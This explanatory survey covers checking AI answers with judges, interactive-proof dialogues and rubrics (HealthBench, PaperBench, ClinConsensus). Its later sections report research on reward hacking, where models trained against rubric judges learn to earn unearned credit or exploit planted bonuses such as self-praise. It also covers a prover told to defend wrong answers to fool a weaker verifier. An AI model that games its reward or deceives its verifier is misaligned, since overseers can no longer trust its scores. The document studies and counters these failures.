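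Disagreement between judges causes different problems for spot checks. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose instead that a second judge would contradict the first on 1% of questions. If an honest prover records the first judge's answers and the verifier puts 300 of the questions to the second judge, at least one answer will differ about 95% of the time, and the verifier will reject the honest record. Allowing a few mismatches would solve this, but the computation would then have to tolerate a rate of false answers higher than the judges' normal rate of disagreement.

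Taking the majority answer of several judges works well against independent mistakes. If each judge errs independently on 10% of questions, the majority of five judges errs on fewer than 1%. This works less well if judges disagree systematically. Suppose 20% of the questions about a rental contract depend on whether the judge puts landlords or tenants first, and 60% of judges favour landlords. If a new panel of five is drawn for each question, the panels will favour tenants on about 32% of these questions, or 6% of all questions. Panels of 101 would reduce the share of all questions to about 0.4%, so large panels can make the answers consistent with the majority's view.

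However, if the company starts recruiting its judges from a tenants' association, all the contested answers can change at once. A computation that tolerates changes in 1% of its answers has no protection against a change in 20%. Asking more members of the association doesn't help, because they give the same answers. The robustness assumption can therefore hold within each group of judges even though the computation gives different results for different groups.

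### A reviewer who makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that debate and spot checks both define correctness by the human's answers. The paper instead assumes that the claim is true or false independently of the reviewer, who may make mistakes in checking it. Its guarantees explicitly exclude contested judgments.

The guarantees depend on three probabilities for each round of checking:

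- the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, which must be at most *q*
- the chance that the reviewer carries out the check correctly, which must be at least *c*
- the chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply when the claim is true, which must be at least *a*

In the worst case, where a mistaken check always passes a false claim, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

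Suppose a reviewer checks the school's original timetable by picking one of its three clashing pairs at random in each round. An invalid timetable has at least one pair in the same slot, so a correct check finds a clash at least a third of the time, and *q* is 2/3. If the reviewer carries out 90% of checks correctly, an invalid timetable passes a round with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.7. Checking all three pairs would be simpler here, but random checks are useful when the list is too long to go through.

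The reviewer starts with a score of 1, divides it by 0.7 after each pass, and rejects the timetable at the first failure. To limit false acceptance to 5%, the reviewer accepts only when the score reaches 20, which takes nine passes. An invalid timetable passes each check with probability at most 0.7, and a failure sets the score to 0, so the expected score never exceeds 1. The probability of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, even if the model adapts its replies to everything the reviewer has said.

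A valid timetable also has to pass all nine rounds. If the model's replies are always adequate, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.9⁹, or only 39%. A reviewer who carries out 99% of checks correctly needs eight rounds and accepts a valid timetable with probability at least 92%. If the school wants a guarantee of at least 90%, this reviewer can use eight, nine or ten rounds, but no number of rounds works for the reviewer with 90% reliability. By the paper's calculation, that reviewer would need more than 300 passed checks for a conference schedule with 100 requirements.

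Reviewers may also follow up anything suspicious, as long as each round has a fixed chance of using a random check from the complete list. Passing a round is then weaker evidence, so the review takes longer.

The reviewer's reliability is the hardest of these numbers to establish, because the bound on it has to hold after any conversation, including one in which the model's replies are accurate but worded to confuse. Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out the proposed checks this reliably.

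### Language models as verifiers

Two papers from 2026 tested the same kind of dialogue with a language model as the verifier. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five specific claims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. The researchers compare the answers that the verifier accepted without revision to all the others. They state that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over. Every question has one correct answer, so the experiments test whether a verifier notices mistakes, not how it handles different standards.

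On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the answers the verifier accepted were more often correct than the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, Sedoc and colleagues report that 84.2% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 52.2% of the others. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports 93.5% and 51.1% for the same two models, with fewer answers accepted. The differences are presumably due to a different run or prompt.

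A much simpler method did at least as well in *Trust but Verify*. Sonnet answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of questions, and the agreed answer was correct for 91.5% of those. This method used eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods made partly different mistakes, and on the 107 questions where both were confident, 96.3% of the answers were correct.

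*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also tests Sonnet when it is instructed to defend a wrong answer. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of 198 such answers (6%), and 18 of 198 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference could easily be chance. Both rates were measured with particular instructions, and a prover trained to fool Haiku might succeed much more often.

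On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the same pair gave a misleading signal. Only 15.2% of the accepted answers were correct, about seven percentage points lower than for the rest, though this difference could be chance. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, still gave a useful signal: 59.0% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 31.0% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku knew too little about the subjects, so it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all.

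## Rubrics that split a judgment into criteria

In those dialogues, the verifier gave one verdict on a whole answer. With a rubric, it judges each of several criteria separately. Nobody can write a program that recognises every good reply to a worried patient, but a doctor can list what a good reply would include and which mistakes it would avoid. The list and a pass mark together define a relation that contains every answer with a high enough score, though this relation only approximates the doctor's own standard.

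### Scoring one medical answer

Suppose someone writes that their 75-year-old father takes a blood thinner and hit his head an hour ago, but feels fine. They ask what to do. A doctor might write this rubric for the reply:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the family to take him to an emergency department now | +8 |
| Explains that blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely | +4 |
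| Lists warning signs, such as vomiting or confusion | +3 |
| Suggests bringing a list of his medicines | +1 |
| Says it is safe to wait because he feels fine | −4 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for such rubrics. Each criterion *k* has a weight *wₖ*, which is its points, and a verdict *gₖ*, which is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The score is

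(Σ₊ *wₖgₖ* + Σ₋ |*wₖ*|(1 − *gₖ*)) / Σ |*wₖ*|

where Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ covers those with negative weights, and the last sum covers them all. An answer gains points by meeting a positive criterion or by avoiding a negative one.

A reply might read, "Take him to the emergency department now, even though he feels fine. Blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more likely." It meets the first two criteria and avoids the mistake, so it scores (8 + 4 + 4) / 20 = 80%. Another common method subtracts points for mistakes and divides by the most points an answer could earn, which gives 12 / 16 = 75%. The two methods always rank answers to the same question in the same order, but an empty reply scores 20% with the first method, because it avoids the mistake, and 0% with the second.

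Two other replies both score 60%. One only tells the family to go to the emergency department. The other explains the risk, lists warning signs and suggests bringing a list of medicines, but never tells them to go. The first is far more useful, but the score doesn't reflect this. Five yes-or-no criteria can sort answers into at most 32 groups, and adding up the points merges some of these. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression, in which different behaviours receive the same reward.

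No pass mark can separate these two replies. The doctor could instead make the first criterion a requirement, so that any reply without it scores 0, but then the wording of that criterion matters much more. Suppose a reply says "Call an ambulance now" and explains the risk of bleeding. A judge who applies the first criterion literally would give it 40% under the original rubric and 0 under the stricter one, though calling an ambulance may be the best advice for a family without a car.

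### Good answers by another route

The ambulance reply would pass if the criterion were "gets him urgent medical assessment". *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, a 2026 catalogue of rubric problems, lists as a defect criteria that require one tool or method when several would work. The software tests that required a function called `get_annotation` had the same defect.

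Sometimes a rubric's author cannot describe the purpose of a step so simply and has to rely on the judge. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trained a small model to prove theorems, instructs the judge to grade a valid proof that differs from the expected one by matching its steps to the rubric steps that play the same logical role, and to deduct points only for actual faults. This is fairer, but the judge must understand the unfamiliar proof.

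German law gives exam candidates a similar protection. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK* that examiners must not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. They also must not penalise a mistake again in later steps that follow from it. Nagl found no test of how automatic graders of legal answers handle either situation.

Rubric writers can find some of these problems by testing a rubric on real attempts. *RubricCraft* (2026) calls a criterion unfair if attempts that do what the task intended still fail it. Its method picks out criteria that many attempts fail, then re-examines the evidence to decide whether the attempts or the criterion are at fault. After a revision, the judge grades the same attempts again, so any change in the scores comes from the grading. This testing can only reveal approaches that a person or model has already tried.

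### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which ones an answer meets.

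To validate this grader, OpenAI collected verdicts from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians, on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one answer, usually judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The data cover only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, so they don't show how often physicians would agree on the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

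GPT-4.1's *macro-F1* against the physicians was 0.709. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that it identifies. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met". The average matters because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. By HealthBench's measure, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often. It therefore grades about as well as another physician, but many verdicts are still open to dispute.

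Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of this disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the other 81.8% depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions with more context might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

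Scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32.0% and gpt-5-thinking, a 2025 model, scored 67.2%. On a harder subset, they scored 0.0% and 46.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that o3 and GPT-4.1 had already outscored physicians who answered without AI.

A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, uses clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own rubric, and a score adjusted for length because longer answers can otherwise score higher. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make a model fail. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, who created it, asked specialists to answer every case with unlimited time and web access. The best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, outscored the specialists.

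### Where to set the pass mark

HealthBench has no pass mark, so an answer can make up for a serious omission with many minor points. ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, gives no credit below a minimum. Each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. To set the minimum, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so they set the minimum at 10. An answer that meets fewer than ten criteria scores 0, one that meets ten scores 1/21, and each further criterion adds another 1/21. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% by this measure.

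The median physician's answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score 0. The physicians may have rushed, but a rubric also tends to include everything that experts consider worth saying, which is more than any of them would say to one patient. A good answer can therefore score low because it is brief.

The grader also affects how hard the pass mark is to reach. On a shared set of answers from 11 models, two groups of physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria to be met, but GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, accepted only 36.9%. Physicians graded the answers used to set the pass mark, so GPT-5.1 holds models to a stricter standard than physicians applied to those answers.

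A minimum count doesn't ensure that an answer includes the most important points either, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore how serious an error is. PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work with patient records, instead requires an agent to pass two separate parts. According to *InclusionMed*, programs check whether the agent made the right changes to the record, while a rubric covers its reasoning and documentation.

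### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used much longer rubrics to test whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree that divides a paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Together, the 20 trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria.

Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores of the branches below it. Suppose a small tree gives the method a weight of 3 and the results a weight of 1. An agent that meets two of three equally weighted criteria for the method, and none for the results, scores 3/4 × 2/3 = 50%. Strictly, an agent replicates a paper only if it reproduces the results. PaperBench also gives credit for code that looks correct and for experiments that ran, to measure partial progress.

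Because each paper counts equally towards the final score, criteria in short rubrics carry more weight. The shortest rubric has 69 criteria and the longest has 1,963, so a criterion in the shortest counts on average 28 times as much as one in the longest.

One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. Starace and colleagues say that many other versions would be "no less valid". An agent's score therefore reflects one set of priorities, which the agent has to infer from the paper because it cannot see the rubric.

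To test automatic judges, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83 against these grades and cost $66 per attempt. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830, and the researchers estimated that a human expert would cost about $1,200. They treated the human grades as correct, so these figures do not show how much two experts would agree.

When the benchmark launched in April 2025, the best agent in the main test, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. These scores are a baseline from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

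### From grading to training

A rubric score can also serve as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a special case of this, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge scored them with a rubric for that question.

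They tried adding up separate verdicts, as in the formula above, and giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating generally worked better. Training on it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on ratings from a judge without a rubric. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, so that gain cannot come merely from learning to satisfy rubric graders.

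A further experiment trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 of its other conversations:

| What the judge used to rate answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without expert help was about as useful as a reference answer. Rubrics written from a reference answer gave the best result, and they kept the expert's knowledge without requiring the model to match the expert's wording.

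*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied a similar idea to 130,000 everyday requests. For each request, models of different sizes wrote answers, and a larger model then listed the ways an answer could fail. These became a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each with an importance from 0 to 100. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, averaged over 25 attempts, and a program also checked items such as "contains three commas". Training then favoured the higher-scoring of two answers to the same request.

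This improved the model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions, the score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 76.1%, which is good evidence that the checklist itself helped. One of the reward models did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. Early versions rewarded some answers that merely described what a good answer would contain, so the researchers added a general requirement to address the request directly.

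### What each choice costs

The simplest way to save work is to use one rubric for every question. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list, with items such as "contains correct information", gave worse results than question-specific rubrics because the list missed what each question required. Similarly, in ClinConsensus, models met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across cases, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about a particular case's clinical content. However, physicians took 8 to 16 hours to write each case and its rubric, plus 2 to 4 hours for review.

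Models can do some of the rubric writing. In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that models wrote from a reference answer were as useful for training as the physicians' rubrics. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues found that models summarised papers well but could not write reliable rubrics on their own. Reviewers also find it hard to spot errors in such long rubrics.

Weights let an author distinguish essential points from minor ones, but they had little effect in training. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without importance labels. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%. These averages do not show that weights are unnecessary in a particular case. With equal weights, the reply that never sends the father to hospital would score 80%, and the one that only sends him there would score 40%.

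Yes-or-no criteria are easier to apply consistently than a numerical scale, because judges don't have to agree on what a 6 means. But an answer that lists one warning sign may get the same credit as an answer that lists five. *Analysis of Tools Used in Assessing Technical Skills and Operative Competence*, a review of surgical training, describes the same problem with checklists, which record whether a trainee performed a step but not how well. A graded scale captures more of these differences in quality.

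### Rubrics and overall judgment

The alternative to a rubric is *holistic* grading, in which a judge considers the whole answer and gives one grade or picks the better of two answers. One argument for rubrics is that holistic grades can vary widely between graders. Nagl cites a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script using a model solution but no points scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Rubrics generally help graders agree, especially with examples and training, though some graders remain stricter than others.

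Rubrics also help automatic judges. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in exam scores when the judges had a rubric. Without one, scores were higher and differed more between judges. Most of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, so splitting the judgment into criteria may have contributed little.

Separate verdicts also make a score easier to challenge. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined a Korean study in which language models' essays scored 18.35 points higher than students' on a 100-point rubric. Spelling norms and a suitable register accounted for 8.19 points of that gap. A teacher who cares mainly about argument could see this and give spelling and register less weight, which would be impossible if each essay had only a single grade.

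However, adding up separate verdicts can miss how parts of an answer interact. Suppose a reply about the father meets all four positive criteria but also says it is safe to wait because he feels fine. A doctor reading the whole reply would notice that it contradicts itself, but it still scores 16 / 20 = 80%, the same as the short, clear reply at the start.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for holistic judgment. The researchers designed answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored some answers with rubrics and compared others in pairs. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. But a comparison shows only which answer is better, so both could still be unacceptable. It also gives no reasons that the losing side could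 contest.

Rubrics can also omit important qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare a medical model's answers before and after training on rubric scores. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalised errors or padding. The judges without rubrics could have biases of their own, but the same models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal came from the rubrics.

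Medical educators have compared the two approaches for decades, with mixed results. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores were unreliable and correlated only 0.19 with ratings of overall performance, compared with 0.85 for a scale of nine broader competencies. By contrast, *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, found the checklist more reliable than the overall rating. Its checklist scored each item on a five-point scale, which the researchers suggest may explain why it did better than the yes-or-no checklists in earlier studies.

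Graders can use holistic comparisons to find gaps in a rubric. If both replies about the father score 80% but doctors consistently prefer the short one to the contradictory one, the rubric's author can make "does not say it is safe to wait" a requirement.

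## Training a model against a rubric or a judge

If a judge wrongly accepts some answers during training, the model learns to produce more answers like them, as it would with a faulty checker. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

The rubric for the father who hit his head gives three points for listing warning signs. A careless judge might award them for the phrase "watch him for any warning signs", which doesn't name any. Suppose one reply in 200 from the untrained model contains this phrase, and the judge grades the criterion correctly in all the others. A test on ordinary replies would put the judge's accuracy at 99.5%. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.5, about half of all replies will contain it after 13 rounds. After 20 rounds 94% will, and by then the same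 judge will be wrong on this criterion for nearly every reply.

Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that a single scoring error can also reverse what the model learns, because training compares answers to the same question with each other. Suppose four answers deserve 80%, 60%, 60% and 60%. The average is 65%, so training makes the last answer less likely. If the judge gives that answer three undeserved points out of 20, its score rises to 75% and the average to about 69%, so training makes it more likely.

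In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that judges' scores on fixed tests did not predict how reliable the judges were in training. They also found that models learned to game even judges that reason before grading.

### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the training verifier, which is the judge that supplies the reward. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel's verdicts were not used in training.

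Before choosing the two judges, the researchers compared them with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained model's answers:

| Judge and subject | Agrees with the panel | Accepts what the panel rejects | Rejects what the panel accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

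Even with 83% agreement, wrong acceptances make up 10% of all verdicts but roughly a third of those that earn points, because the panel gave the untrained model only about a quarter of the available points in medicine. This matters because the model learns what to do more of only from the verdicts that earn points.

To follow the problem through training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit:

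exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the reply about the father first earns only eight points, for sending him to an emergency department. At the next check, the judge also credits the explanation (4 points), the warning signs (3) and the list of medicines (1). If the whole panel rejects only the warning signs, the exploitation rate is three of the eight newly credited points, or 37.5%.

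| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. This measure is conservative, because it treats an award as valid if even one panel member accepts it. The model did improve at first, and the panel's score in that run rose from 24.6% to 37.9%, but it then slipped to 36.0% while the training judge's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. When the model was trained with the strong judge, its HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

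With the weak judge, exploitation rates followed almost the same path in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. The effect therefore isn't limited to small models.

### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong awards into three kinds. The examples here apply them to the father's case.

| Error | Share | Example |
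|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three warning signs, and the reply gives one |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The reply never explains the risk, but the judge infers it from the advice to go to hospital |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion is about bleeding inside the skull, and the reply mentions bruises |

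The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share of each type was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. Language models classified the errors, so the exact shares are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether judges check for the required content. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

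The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the judges gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced the share of answers that got credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 25 points more with GPT-5.4-mini.

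### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A perfect judge would have solved only part of the problem. Suppose a long reply about the father meets all four positive criteria and avoids the one listed mistake, but also recommends aspirin for his headache. This advice is dangerous because aspirin makes bleeding more likely. No criterion mentions aspirin, so a judge that applies the rubric correctly must give the reply 100%.

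As described earlier, the panel preferred the trained medical model when judging with rubrics and the original when judging without them. That reversal came from the run with the *strong* judge. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings without rubrics rose from 4.6 to 5.6 for completeness, but fell from 4.9 to 4.0 for factual accuracy and from 5.7 to 2.8 for conciseness. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding something, down from 51.6%.

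A possible explanation for these figures is that a rubric's author can list what an answer should contain but not every way it might go wrong. The model would then earn points by adding material, and each added claim may be false. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, since they did not test whether training on rubrics with more penalties improved the answers.

The overall rating without rubrics fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 rather than 2.26 points in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

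### Why the panel does not settle the matter

All these measurements treat the panel as the better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a stronger reference, not ground truth, and their checks give reasons for caution. They compared the models with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. Panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, while the strong training judge scored 80.1 and 80.2 in the two subjects and the weak one 74.5 and 76.3. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were only slightly closer to the experts than the strong judge they were supposed to correct, and GPT-5.4 was slightly further away. The panel members also agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so they may well share mistakes, and requiring all three to reject an award won't remove shared mistakes.

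The exploitation rates of 15% to 28% with the strong judge could therefore include many cases in which the panel was wrong. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is better supported, because the experts' verdicts also distinguish the two.

Even without rubrics, the panel had instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Most doctors would probably agree with that standard, but the comparison with experts covered single criteria, so it doesn't show whether doctors would share the panel's overall preference. Each configuration also had only one training run.

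### Noticing when training has stopped helping

One response is to stop training before the damage outweighs the gains. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because with the weak judge it was still at or near its peak when training ended. Asking the panel at every check works but is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers. They then calculate how probable the model finds each of these answers with the rubric in view and without it:

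gap = average of [log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question and rubric)]

The gap is averaged over tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap near zero means that the model now answers without the rubric much as it would with it. There was plenty of room for improvement, since even the untrained medical model scored 75% with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without it.

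The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. But the gap compares the model with its own attempt to satisfy the rubric, so it can't measure what the rubric leaves out.

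Such warning signals are hard to test because nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins in an ordinary run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. In its test environment, CHERRL, an answer's reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has some irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers recorded the judge's score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

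In six of eight runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a feature that earned a bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It found a feature sooner when the feature was more common in good answers relative to bad ones. Blessing phrases were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model took until step 460. This makes sense because early training also reinforces whatever accompanies good answers. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

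Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking begins, without access to the separate scores. Its best version was off from the reference point by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, while simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation failed to detect hacking in three of the runs. The tests covered one planted fault at a time, but real judges have many faults at once. The agent only flags hacking, so someone still has to repair the reward.

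### Making the rubric a moving target

A model trained against a fixed rubric can, over time, learn to exploit the rubric's weak points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the criteria at random at each training step. It scores every answer to a given question on the same remaining criteria, so that the scores are comparable.

Randomly removing criteria favours the same answers on average but makes some of the rewards less dependable. Suppose one reply leads the others by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average two points. But the first lead is either zero or four, with a standard deviation of two points, while the second has a standard deviation of one. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore a less reliable source of reward than a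 broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged them during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, scored them on other benchmarks. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it rose to 72%. The table shows the average score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter models late in training.

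| Criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Across all model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and removing 60% gave slightly worse results than removing none. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with more than 21 without dropout. In medicine, the peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so the method mainly helps a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

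Dropout works less well when the rubric contains duplicate criteria. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria as a group gave better results. A method that shifts weight towards the criteria that best separate the current answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because it concentrates the reward on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

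Unlike dropout, Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, rewrites criteria between stages of training, based on how the model has been answering. For example, a loosely worded criterion such as "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision has to bring the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel on separate answers, and another check has to confirm that it keeps the original requirement. The method also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer meets the requirement, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts.

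On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary training with a fixed judge by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three models. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of it. When the rubric's wording and weights were kept fixed, one model lost 3.2 of its 13.0 points of accuracy on difficult HealthBench conversations, which suggests that revising them helped. Training from scratch with the final rubric achieved only 5% of the full method's gain, so the timing of the changes may matter as well as the wording. All these results come from one run per configuration, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

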